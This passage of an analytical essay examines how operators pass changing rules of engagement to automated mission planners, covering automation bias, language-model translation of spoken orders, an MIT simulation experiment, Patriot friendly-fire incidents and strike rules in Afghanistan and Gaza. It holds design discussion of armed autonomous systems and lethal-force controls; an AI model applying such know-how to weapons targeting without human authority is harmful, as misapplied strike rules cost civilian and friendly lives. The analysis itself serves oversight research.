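The nine operators were busy only 44% of the time on average, and this did not differ significantly between prompting intervals. But even they searched less area when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every two minutes. A planner should therefore prompt the operator immediately when the rules change, but hold back prompts about minor improvements.

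### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's proposals too readily. Clare attributes it to operators being unable to see how the software reached a solution or judge whether it is good, especially under time pressure. The bias can make operators complacent, weaken their skills and reduce their situation awareness, which is how well they know what is happening and what will happen next.

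This habit could do harm, since the obedient operator found far fewer targets by accepting every proposal. That operator generally responded in under half a second, which is too little time to check a plan against the ROE. But the comparison doesn't show how common the habit is, because obedience was the operator's assigned role. Most of the real participants instead ignored some or all of the prompts, which is also risky because an ignored proposal may be one that would have removed a forbidden strike. Participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and none of the nine had served. Soldiers may therefore be more inclined to distrust a planner than to obey it, though the sample is too small to be sure.

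A display that lists the strikes in each plan beside the rule in force could make careless approval less likely, because the operator would compare the plan with the rule instead of looking for the fullest shape. Designers need to test such displays on ordinary users. Thrun and colleagues drew a plan as a hilly surface on which vehicles move uphill, away from threats and towards the goal, and found it hard to explain to newcomers.

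### Orders in ordinary language

If operators could tell the planner about the new rule, they would not have to find the right setting. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) argues that conventional controls add to workload by making operators break each intention into a long series of machine instructions. Thrun's team offered optional speech input two decades ago, but language models can handle much freer wording.

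In November 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator software. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the software is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet on land, at sea and in the air.

The most useful measurements for rule changes come from warehouse robots. Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to Nav2*, had language models turn English instructions into structured policies with destinations, closed zones, time limits and exceptions. Ordinary software then checked each policy before the robot's navigation system used it. They tested four small models, which run on a local workstation, and a conventional program that looks for keywords:

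| System | Correct policies accepted, out of 150 | Wrong policies accepted | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 44 | 101 | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 2.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 1.7 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 1.8 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 3.0 seconds |

The software rejected the remaining policies, which is inconvenient but usually safe. The wrong policies it accepted are more worrying. The four models produced 40 of these, and six left out part of the instruction, either a closed zone or a rule about keeping away from people. The checks could not catch these omissions. If an operator says "go to the east pier but stay out of the ferry lane" and the model drops the second half, "go to the east pier" is still a valid order.

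Contradictory instructions caused a similar problem. Individual models recognised between 45 and all 100 of the contradictory instructions. The later checks raised the number rejected to at least 96, but they can miss a contradiction when a model drops one of the two conflicting clauses, because the rest can look consistent.

The system must also determine how long a restriction lasts. Chae and colleagues keep permanent and timed restrictions separate from the mission, so they survive a new order. An ordinary restriction lapses unless the next order repeats it. At the port, an operator might say "search the north bay and make no strikes" and, ten minutes later, "now search the south bay". The second order would silently end the ban on strikes. ROE therefore belong with the permanent and timed restrictions, which only an explicit order can remove.

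Two other defaults that make sense in a warehouse would be dangerous in an armed system. When the software rejects an instruction, the robot continues its previous mission, so planned strikes would go ahead if a ban on them was badly worded. Instructions that arrive during a mission also join a queue, where a ban might wait behind a routine search order. A military version would need to give bans priority and suspend strikes whenever it could not interpret a message about the use of force.

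*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) adds a speech step before planning. It translates spoken commands from several languages into English, filters out unsafe ones, and has a language model arrange a fixed set of allowed actions into a plan for a simulated swarm. The faster of two speech translators took about four seconds per command. After extra training, the chosen model produced valid plans for 72% of 50 test commands with no examples in its instructions, and for 98% with two examples. A plan counts as valid if it has the right format and uses only allowed actions, so a plan to search the wrong bay would pass.

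Models that run the whole mission have more chances to go wrong. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of ten simulated drones, with ten runs of each mission. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. One mission had an explicit rule: after collecting readings from ground sensors, turn on the irrigation if the average humidity is below 57% or the average temperature is above 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. The rule called for irrigation about half the time, so choosing at random would have worked about as well.

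GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when the rule did not call for it, which in a military system would resemble firing without permission. DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to irrigate when it should have, and GLM 4.7 applied the rule correctly every time. The percentages are rough because they come from only ten runs, and newer models would probably do better, but ordinary code can compare two numbers without error. A language model can translate the operator's words into a rule, but conventional software should apply it.

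The checkpoint system with ten written ROE has a different weakness. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, by Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), the software gives the model only the three rules whose wording is closest to the command, so an order to "clear the road at the north gate" might not retrieve the rule on lethal force. With so few rules, it would be safer to include them all. The same model, given different instructions, also checks each decision, so it may well miss its own mistakes. In the team's simulated missions, the best model succeeded every time, with a delay of about four seconds.

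Some systems keep checking after the vehicles start to move. *UAVGENT* (2026) stores the operator's instruction as an order to hold position, track or search. A language model repeatedly compares the drones' positions with that order and corrects any drones that stray. This helps when a vehicle fails to carry out the plan, but if the model turned the instruction into the wrong order, it will keep steering the drones towards the wrong goal.

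Armies already have a way to catch misunderstandings. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe confirmation briefs, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and back briefs, in which they explain how they plan to carry out the mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies the idea to a scenario in which a ground robot has to carry an injured soldier to safety. The commander tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed, and the robot replies with the mission, its route and the main constraints.

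A reply like this could reveal a missing ban, provided the software generates it from the stored rule. If a language model only paraphrases the operator's sentence, the reply may include a ban that never reached the planner.

Because confirmation takes time, the planner should apply a ban immediately and have the operator check the details afterwards. It should act on permission to strike only after the operator has confirmed it, because a missile strike on a fishing boat cannot be undone. A mistaken ban could let a speedboat reach the harbour, but the operator can lift the ban.

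## An experiment with rules that changed every five minutes

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Clare directly tested how well operators pass new rules to a planner. Thirty people each flew two simulated missions on OPS-USERS, one under a single standing rule and one under rules that changed every five minutes. Clare described the experiment in a 2010 thesis, and Clare and colleagues published a shorter account with further analysis in December 2012. Planners have improved since then, but 87% of the participants already found this one fast enough, so the main lessons are about people and interfaces.

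### Missions, rules and interfaces

The participants were 21 men and nine women, nearly all of them students, with an average age of 21. Only one had military experience. They received $10 an hour, and the person with the best mission results won a $100 gift card. Everyone worked through a slide tutorial, practised for 15 minutes and passed a five-question quiz, some on their second attempt.

Each mission lasted 20 minutes. The operator supervised the usual four vehicles and had to find ten hidden targets, which were tanks and boats moving slowly along set paths. Three targets were hostile, three were friendly and four were unknown. The operator later learned from chat messages that two of the unknown targets were hostile. The simulated sensors detected every target within their view and raised no false alarms.

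| Mission | Time | Rule sent to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Start | Track all found targets and destroy all hostile ones |
| Changing | Start | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets; tracking is low priority; destroy no hostile targets |
| Changing | 5 minutes | Search the south-east and south-west; track known targets second; destroy no hostile targets |
| Changing | 10 minutes | Track all targets closely and lose none; save fuel second; destroy hostile targets third |
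| Changing | 15 minutes | Destroy all hostile targets, which are now high priority |

The ban on strikes applied from the start of the changing mission, and headquarters repeated it at five minutes and lifted it at ten. The rules on force therefore only became looser. The experiment tested whether operators can keep to a ban and then act on a new permission, but not the more dangerous case in which a ban arrives while the armed drone is already flying towards its target.

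Clare divided the participants into three groups of ten, each with a different interface. Fixed-goal users had the original planner and could not change its goals. Single-goal users could select one of the planner's five goals at a time, such as area coverage or the destruction of hostile targets. Combination users could select any number of goals, which the planner weighted equally. Everyone could add search tasks, reject plans and refuse launches. Participants kept the same interface for both missions, and Clare balanced the order of the missions so that practice would not favour either one.

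Clare expected adjustable goals to improve overall performance and obedience to the rules, and to reduce workload. The averages give only partial support:

| Measure | Fixed goals | Single goal | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 10, standard mission | 7.2 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Targets found out of 10, changing mission | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing mission | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
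| Area covered, standard mission | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Area covered, changing mission | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Time that targets were under tracking, standard mission | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Time that targets were under tracking, changing mission | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Hostile targets destroyed out of 5, standard mission | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hostile targets destroyed out of 5, changing mission | Left out | 3.2 | 3.9 |
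| People who destroyed a target during the ban | 0 | 3 | 0 |

### Searching for targets

Across the three groups, operators found an average of 8.1 targets in the standard mission and 9.0 in the changing one, an increase of 11%. If only chance were at work, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.005 (the p-value). The area covered hardly differed between the missions or between the interfaces.

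Fixed-goal users accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. They found 1.8 more targets under changing rules, while single-goal users found 0.4 more and combination users 0.5 more. The ability to change the planner's goals therefore can't explain most of the improvement, because fixed-goal users didn't have it. The other two groups had less room to improve, though, since they had already found more than eight of the ten targets in the standard mission.

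Adjustable goals may have helped more at the start. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding new targets was the top priority, single-goal users found 7.0 targets, over one more than either other group. Clare suggests that a single-goal interface works best when the mission has one goal. Selecting only area coverage frees vehicles from tracking so they can search.

But combination users could also have selected area coverage alone. If they did worse, it was presumably because they selected other goals too, but Clare does not report what each group selected in those five minutes. The single-goal users did not cover significantly more area in that time. They may have searched better places or been lucky. With ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for their lead over the fixed-goal users is about 0.3 to 2.1 targets.

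Clare also calculated a target-finding score that takes speed into account. For each target, Clare divided the time taken to find it by the 1,200 seconds of the mission, and gave a missed target a ratio of 1. Adding up the ten ratios and dividing by the number of targets found gives an average time ratio. The score is one minus a tenth of that average:

score = 1 − (average time ratio ÷ 10)

Dividing by ten pushes almost every realistic result above 0.9. Fixed-goal users scored 0.938 in the standard mission and 0.965 in the changing one, which looks like an improvement of less than 3%. Working backwards, the average time ratios were 0.62 and 0.35, a fall of 44%. Multiplying each ratio by the 20 minutes of the mission makes the gap easier to see:

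| Interface | Standard mission | Changing mission |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | 0.938, or 12.4 minutes | 0.965, or 7.0 minutes |
| Single goal | 0.957, or 8.6 minutes | 0.969, or 6.2 minutes |
| Combination | 0.948, or 10.4 minutes | 0.965, or 7.0 minutes |

The formula adds 20 minutes for every missed target and then divides the total by the number of targets found, so these figures are not typical search times. Judging by the average numbers of targets found, fixed-goal users took roughly four to five minutes for each target they found in either mission. Most of the gap between their scores in the two missions comes from the targets they missed in the standard mission.

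### Strikes during the ban

Three of the 30 participants, all single-goal users, destroyed a hostile target during the ten-minute ban. Each seems to have mistakenly selected destruction as a goal and then mistakenly approved the launch.

The fixed-goal users had more opportunities to break the ban because their planner kept proposing strikes. All ten cancelled at least one strike in the changing mission, and nine cancelled two or more, for a total of at least 19 cancellations. None of them let a forbidden strike through.

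With adjustable goals, forbidden strikes rarely reached the approval window, but operators were worse at stopping the ones that did. Clare counted only one cancellation in all the missions that single-goal and combination users flew. If these users answered every request, they approved at least three forbidden strikes and refused at most one. Approval worked well when the planner had proposed the strike unprompted, but badly when the operator's choice of goal had led to it. This is plausible because an operator who forgets the ban when choosing a goal will probably still have forgotten it when the approval window opens. Showing the current rule in that window might have helped.

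Single-goal users also changed goals more often. They averaged 28.3 changes per mission, or one every 42 seconds, while combination users averaged 12.4, or one every 97 seconds. They changed the goal in 67% of their visits to the planning screen, against 35.5% for combination users. The difference is partly due to the messages. At five minutes, headquarters asked for both searching and tracking, which a combination user could select together, while a single-goal user had to alternate between them or neglect one.

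Clare and colleagues think such frequent switching probably led to the violations, since each change is another chance to make a mistake. The thesis is more cautious and also lists inexperience, poor training and poor design as possible causes. Comparing how often the three violators and the other seven single-goal users changed goals would help settle this. If the violators did so no more often, switching would be a weaker explanation.

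In the final survey, 97% of participants (29 of 30) indicated that they understood the rule changes and how to carry them out. At least two of the three violators must have been among them, so asking the violators whether they understood the rules would not have revealed the problem.

The performance measures would not have revealed it either, because the count of hostile targets destroyed apparently includes forbidden strikes. Single-goal users destroyed 32 targets in the changing mission, and at least three of those strikes broke the rules. Clare also scored how quickly operators destroyed a target after labelling it hostile, which would favour an operator who broke the ban over one who waited for permission. The gift card went to the person with the best performance figures, so participants may have had a small incentive to strike early.

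Fisher's exact test can show whether the pattern might be chance. Given three violators, it calculates the probability that all three would be single-goal users if the interface made no difference. There are 4,060 ways to choose three people out of 30, and in 120 of them all three are single-goal users, so the probability is 120 ÷ 4,060, or about 0.03.

That result depends on combining the other two groups, which had very different interfaces. Three of the ten single-goal users broke the ban, compared with none of the ten combination users, which gives a p-value of about 0.21 and is weak evidence. Nobody had predicted that the single-goal users would be the group to break the ban. The probability that all three violators would come from the same group by chance, whichever group it was, is about 0.09.

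The violation rates are also very uncertain. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. For the combination users, the formula for violation-free trials gives an upper bound of 26%. Their interface may well be safer, but ten people without a violation are too few to show that it is safe.

### The cancel button

The fixed-goal users obeyed the ban, but to do so they had to relabel targets as unknown, even when the existing labels were correct. When the planner proposed a strike, a window let the operator either approve it or press a button marked "Cancel: Redesignate to Unknown". The designers had assumed that operators would always have permission to destroy hostile targets, so they expected a refusal only when the label was wrong.

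An operator who refused a strike because of the ban therefore also erased the target's hostile label. To destroy the target later, the operator had to remember it and label it hostile again. Some did this once headquarters lifted the ban, but many did not, which Clare blames on poor design and training. At fifteen minutes, the order was to destroy all hostile targets, but the map now showed some of them as unknown.

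Because of this fault, the fixed-goal group had no usable figures for strikes in the changing mission, so Clare excluded the group from those comparisons. The fault also shows how obeying one rule can make the next harder to obey. The operator needed a way to mark a target as hostile but not yet eligible for attack. Clare recommends adding a label for such targets, or a reminder that the operator has relabelled a target.

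The ban itself probably did little to reduce the number of hostile targets destroyed. Combination users destroyed 3.9 in the changing mission, where they could lawfully do so for only ten minutes, and 3.4 in the standard mission, where they could do so for all twenty. The tracking vehicles could follow hostile targets during the ban, which may have made the armed drone's job easier afterwards.

### Workload and situation awareness

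Rule changes made operators somewhat busier. On average, they spent about 40% of the standard mission and 44% of the changing one on tasks such as labelling targets, answering messages and reviewing plans. They also spent more time in the planning screen when the rules changed. Neither measure differed significantly between the interfaces, so the results did not support Clare's prediction that adjustable goals would save planning time.

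Operators received two questions in the chat window during the changing mission. Their reply times gave a rough measure of spare attention, since a busy operator takes longer to reply. The accuracy of their answers measured situation awareness, as did the share of unknown targets they relabelled correctly after receiving intelligence about them.

| Measure | Fixed goals | Single goal | Combination |
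|---|---|---|---|
| Busy time, standard mission | 40.1% | 42.8% | 38.5% |
| Busy time, changing mission | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Reply time at 235 seconds, changing mission | 21.8 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Reply time at 1,104 seconds, changing mission | 11.5 seconds | 10.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Questions answered correctly, standard mission | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| Questions answered correctly, changing mission | 70% | 85% | 95% |
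| Unknown targets relabelled correctly, standard mission | 40.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly, changing mission | 46.7% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

Combination users did best on most of these measures. Clare suggests that choosing several goals encourages operators to keep track of what is happening, because they have to match the goals to the situation. It may also help them foresee what the vehicles will do under a new plan.

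The evidence for this is limited because each participant had only two questions to answer in the changing mission, so 95% means 19 correct answers out of 20, and 70% means 14. A few lucky guesses could close much of that gap. Reaction times did not differ significantly for two other prompts in the changing mission, which required operators to create search tasks, or for any of the prompts in the standard mission.

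The cancel button may partly explain why the fixed-goal users replied slowly at 235 seconds, when the ban was in force and they were the ones who had to keep refusing strikes. The button may also have lowered their relabelling score, if they labelled a target hostile and then turned it back to unknown by refusing a strike. It cannot fully explain the low score, because they also scored lowest in the standard mission, which had no ban.

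Combination users also rated their own performance highest, at 3.9 on a five-point scale in the standard mission and 3.7 in the changing one, while the other groups' ratings ranged from 2.8 to 3.2. Yet combination users did not perform significantly better overall, and they were no more satisfied with the planner's proposals. An interface that makes operators feel in control may be worth having, but their confidence is poor evidence that they are following the rules.

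Just over half of the participants wrote that they would have liked to assign vehicles to tasks themselves, which none of the interfaces allowed. Three of the 20 people with adjustable goals suspected that the planner favoured some of the selected goals over others. They may have been right, because equally weighted goals can have unequal influence if one goal's score varies much more between plans than another's.

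### How much the statistics can support

Clare ran about 36 statistical tests. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 84%.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05 ÷ 36, or about 0.0014. By Clare's account, these findings still pass:

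- Operators had better target-finding scores in the changing mission.
- They also spent more time in the planning screen in that mission.
- Single-goal users changed goals more often than combination users.
- Combination users rated their performance and confidence higher than fixed-goal users did.

The result for the fixed-goal users' slow replies at 235 seconds is very close to the corrected threshold for significance. The single-goal users' early lead in finding targets (p = 0.02) clearly fails to meet it, as do the differences in situation awareness. Clare reports the correction but still treats anything below 0.05 as significant. The correction is strict, especially when several tests measure related things, so a result that fails it may still be real and is worth following up.

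Clare compared the interfaces on the self-ratings, the chat answers and the relabelling scores using a test that treats all 60 missions as independent, although each participant flew two of them. Someone who is confident in one mission is likely to be confident in the other, so the test counts much of the same evidence twice, and the true p-values are probably higher.

Real differences can also be missed when groups are small. In the standard mission, fixed-goal users found an average of 7.2 targets and single-goal users 8.7. A rough t-test on those averages gives a p-value of about 0.005. Clare's overall test found no significant difference between the interfaces because it pooled this mission with the changing one, in which the three groups were almost level. This comparison is less convincing because it was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that adjustable goals may help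 with searching when searching is not in the orders.

### Why changing rules might have improved the search

It would be surprising if operators worked better simply because their orders kept changing. Clare offers three other explanations. The changing rules may have given operators clearer goals, the repeated messages may have reminded them of their goals, or the targets in that mission may have been easier to find.

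Reminders may have helped later, but they cannot explain the early part of the improvement. Clare and colleagues found that operators located significantly more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission than in the first five minutes of the standard one, whichever interface they used (p < 0.001). During those five minutes, operators in both missions had received only their opening rule, and headquarters had neither changed nor repeated it.

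The content of the opening rules is a better explanation. In the changing mission, operators had orders to cover as much area as possible to find new targets. The standard rule covered tracking and destruction but did not mention searching. The comparison is therefore partly between operators with orders to search and operators with other orders, so it is not surprising that the first group found more targets.

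This would also fit the large improvement among fixed-goal users. They could not tell the planner to put searching first, but they could add search tasks by hand, and an explicit order may have prompted them to do so. Human guidance produced a much larger gain in the separate experiment that Cummings and colleagues analysed, so it could account for the 11% here.

An easier map could have had the same effect. The two missions had different target locations and paths, which kept participants from learning where the targets were. Clare designed the missions to be equally difficult but accepts that they may not have been. Balancing their order cancels out the benefit of practice, but it doesn't correct for a map on which more targets happen to pass close to the base.

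A later analysis gives the map explanation some support. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, sorted the same 60 missions by the number of targets found and compared operators' actions in the best and worst ones. None of the measured actions differed significantly. If better supervision had produced the better results, operators would probably have differed in how often they created search tasks or asked for new plans, though the comparison could have missed a difference because the sample was small.

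The data cannot separate the effect of the map from the effect of the opening rule. Researchers could separate them by having half the participants fly each map under each set of rules. They could also measure the effect of reminders by giving another group the same rule again every five minutes. Until someone does this, the higher search results are not good evidence that frequent rule changes help operators.

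### Students and perfect sensors

Real operators have more training in the rules than MIT students and face consequences for mistakes, and both differences could affect how well they keep to a ban on strikes. Clare notes that an earlier OPS-USERS experiment found no difference in performance or workload between people with and without military experience. Neither measure covers obedience, so the finding doesn't show whether soldiers would keep to a ban more reliably. Even among the participants in this experiment, an exploratory analysis linked more years of education with less area covered, so the results may depend on who the operators are.

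Perfect sensors removed much of the difficulty of applying ROE. An operator could mislabel a target, but the system never missed one in view or reported a boat in empty water. The targets did not hide or change course to escape. The three violations happened under a total ban on strikes, which is about the simplest restriction a commander could issue.

Vehicles can fail in outdoor tests like those of Clare and colleagues. An operator dealing with a failed vehicle would have less attention to spare for a rule change than anyone had in this experiment.

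### Later work from the same laboratory

Operators were busy for about 44% of the time on average, which suggests that they had plenty of capacity left. Clare divided the missions into two-minute periods and found that busy time fell from about 60% at the start to about 30% by the end. In the changing mission, the ban was in force during the busier half, and the order to destroy all hostile targets came when operators had the most time to deal with it. If a ban arrived early in a mission, operators would have to handle it alongside a good deal of other work.

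The same analysis compared the 11 missions that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least. The operators with the best coverage asked for new plans more often, spent less time reviewing each one and created more search tasks, without being significantly busier. This helps explain an odd result in the 2010 thesis, where people who changed goals more often in total covered more area, but people who made more changes per visit to the planning screen covered less. If two operators make the same total number of changes, the one who makes fewer per visit has visited more often. Both results could mean that frequent, short visits work well.

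Clare also analysed a more demanding experiment, in which 31 other people used a planner with fixed goals. They had twice as many targets to find in half the time, faster vehicles and 71% more chat messages. When the software prompted them to review a plan every 30 seconds, they were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission, and they performed no better than when it prompted them every 45 seconds. Earlier research had found that performance can drop significantly above 70%, so a rule change under these conditions would be a much harder test than the one in 2010.

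Operators may protect themselves from overload to some extent. Clare, Maere and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that people successfully moderated their workload by adjusting how often they switched between tasks. This is sensible for routine planning, but an operator who puts off new tasks might also put off reading a message that bans strikes.

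In a further experiment, Clare found that people who often play computer games were more likely to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more, so a warning about the planner's limits might be an easy addition to training. It is less clear whether a warning would also stop people from approving forbidden strikes, because in 2010 the three violators had to select destruction themselves before the planner could propose a strike.

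## Rule changes in military operations

No lives were at risk in Clare's experiment, and the simulated sensors made no errors. Real forces change their rules while reports are unreliable and the enemy is reacting. Governments keep most of the records secret, so the public evidence is incomplete, but it includes kinds of failure missing from the simulation.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the task of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general authority to attack aircraft, but the rules of engagement let them defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

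On the night of 22 March 2003, a missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the jet did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

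The crew had obeyed the ROE, but British investigators concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were far broader than the Iraqi threat required. The rule allowed fire only at anti-radiation missiles, but in practice the software determined what counted as one, and its criteria were broad enough to include a friendly jet coming in to land without a working transponder.

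Poor communications removed another safeguard. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters, and nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The crew could relay voice messages through a neighbouring battery, but McCarthy judges in an MIT thesis on the accident that this would probably have taken too long. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

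*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed but also listed the ROE, the classification criteria, the crew's training and the planning of air routes among the causes.

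After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the Patriot system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before it fired (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

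Under the new procedure, an order to get ready had become an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The new rule had been added to a control designed for another purpose, as with the cancel button in OPS-USERS.

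The Air Force, which controlled the batteries' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission, so Hawley considers that this put Patriot out of action. No battery fired again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the tighter rule was never tested against one.

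American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the ballistic missiles caused no coalition losses.

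The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Automatic fire is much better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators more control. That seems right, but Hawley warns that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening within a minute. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this.

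### Afghanistan, 2009 and 2017

In Afghanistan, people did most of the targeting, so automation contributed little to the effects of rule changes. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, restricted air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for air support in self-defence if they had no other option.

The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths each year:

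| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by Afghan government and international forces | 828 | 596 | −28% |
| Part of these caused by air strikes | 552 | 359 | −35% |
| Caused by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | +41% |

These figures are fairly good evidence that tighter rules helped. The fighting was growing, which would normally have raised the number of deaths caused by each side, but the side that tightened its rules caused fewer. The figures don't show how large the effect was, because the directive covered only half of 2009, McChrystal's predecessor had already issued a tighter directive in September 2008, and a few disastrous strikes can change a year's total.

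Two months after McChrystal's directive, a German colonel near Kunduz obtained American jets by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were, and had them bomb two hijacked fuel tankers. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. The rule depended on information from the person requesting the strike, much as the planner in OPS-USERS depends on the operator's label.

Some soldiers and members of Congress blamed the restrictions for American losses, which rose from about 155 deaths in 2008 to more than 300 in 2009. But the number of American troops roughly doubled in the same period, and many moved into areas the Taliban held. The death toll alone can't show whether the rules led to more deaths, although they may have in particular firefights.

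The rules loosened again in 2017. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told Congress that October that aircraft no longer had to wait until Taliban fighters were close to American or Afghan troops before attacking them. The US Air Force's count of weapons released and the UN's count of civilians killed from the air did not rise together:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons released by US-led aircraft | 1,337 | 4,361 | 7,362 | 7,423 |
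| Civilian deaths from air strikes | 250 | 295 | 536 | 700 |

Critics of the change can point out that civilian deaths nearly tripled in three years, and defenders that the number of weapons rose more than fivefold, so each weapon killed fewer civilians on average. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule change, because the US government also sent more aircraft and wanted more bombing, and much of the increase in 2017 came before Mattis described the change. The death count includes Afghan air force strikes, but the weapons count doesn't. Between 2018 and 2019, deaths rose by 31% although the number of weapons hardly changed.

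Many mistakes in Afghanistan had nothing to do with how strict the rules were. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) cites an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused. People made most of those misidentifications.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a first-hand account of a friendly-fire incident in August 2009. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so Ramos authorised fire. The platoon fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but opposes letting it make the decision.

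### Gaza from October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, the Israeli military's senior command issued an order changing its rules for air strikes. In December 2024, *The New York Times* published an investigation of the change, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

The order let mid-ranking officers attack thousands of sites. According to Ynet's summary of the investigation, the targets included junior Hamas members who had not been priorities in earlier campaigns. Officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Common Dreams adds that, according to the newspaper's report, commanders were allowed to risk more than 100 civilian deaths in some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, and an order on 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in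 total.

The first order therefore changed two of the settings in the port example, the amount of incidental harm allowed and the rank needed to approve it. Letting more officers make that decision would have allowed more strikes each day even without the higher limit.

A limit of 20 also depends on an estimate of how many civilians are present. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the investigation found the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk. If the model estimated 15 people in a building that held 60, the strike would be allowed and could kill three times the permitted number.

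Software also increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual people were to be militants. Intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that some officers spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike.

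If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it wrongly, and an officer could do little to find them in 20 seconds. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. The dispute is therefore about both what the software was and what people did with its output, and outsiders can't settle it without the approval records.

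The military acknowledged that its ROE had changed after 7 October but told the newspaper that its methods had consistently followed the law, Country News reports. The Forward also reports the military's argument that Hamas places itself among civilians and makes no effort to follow the laws of war. Hamas's presence among civilians can raise the number at risk under any rule, but it doesn't establish whether the higher limits were proportionate in particular strikes.

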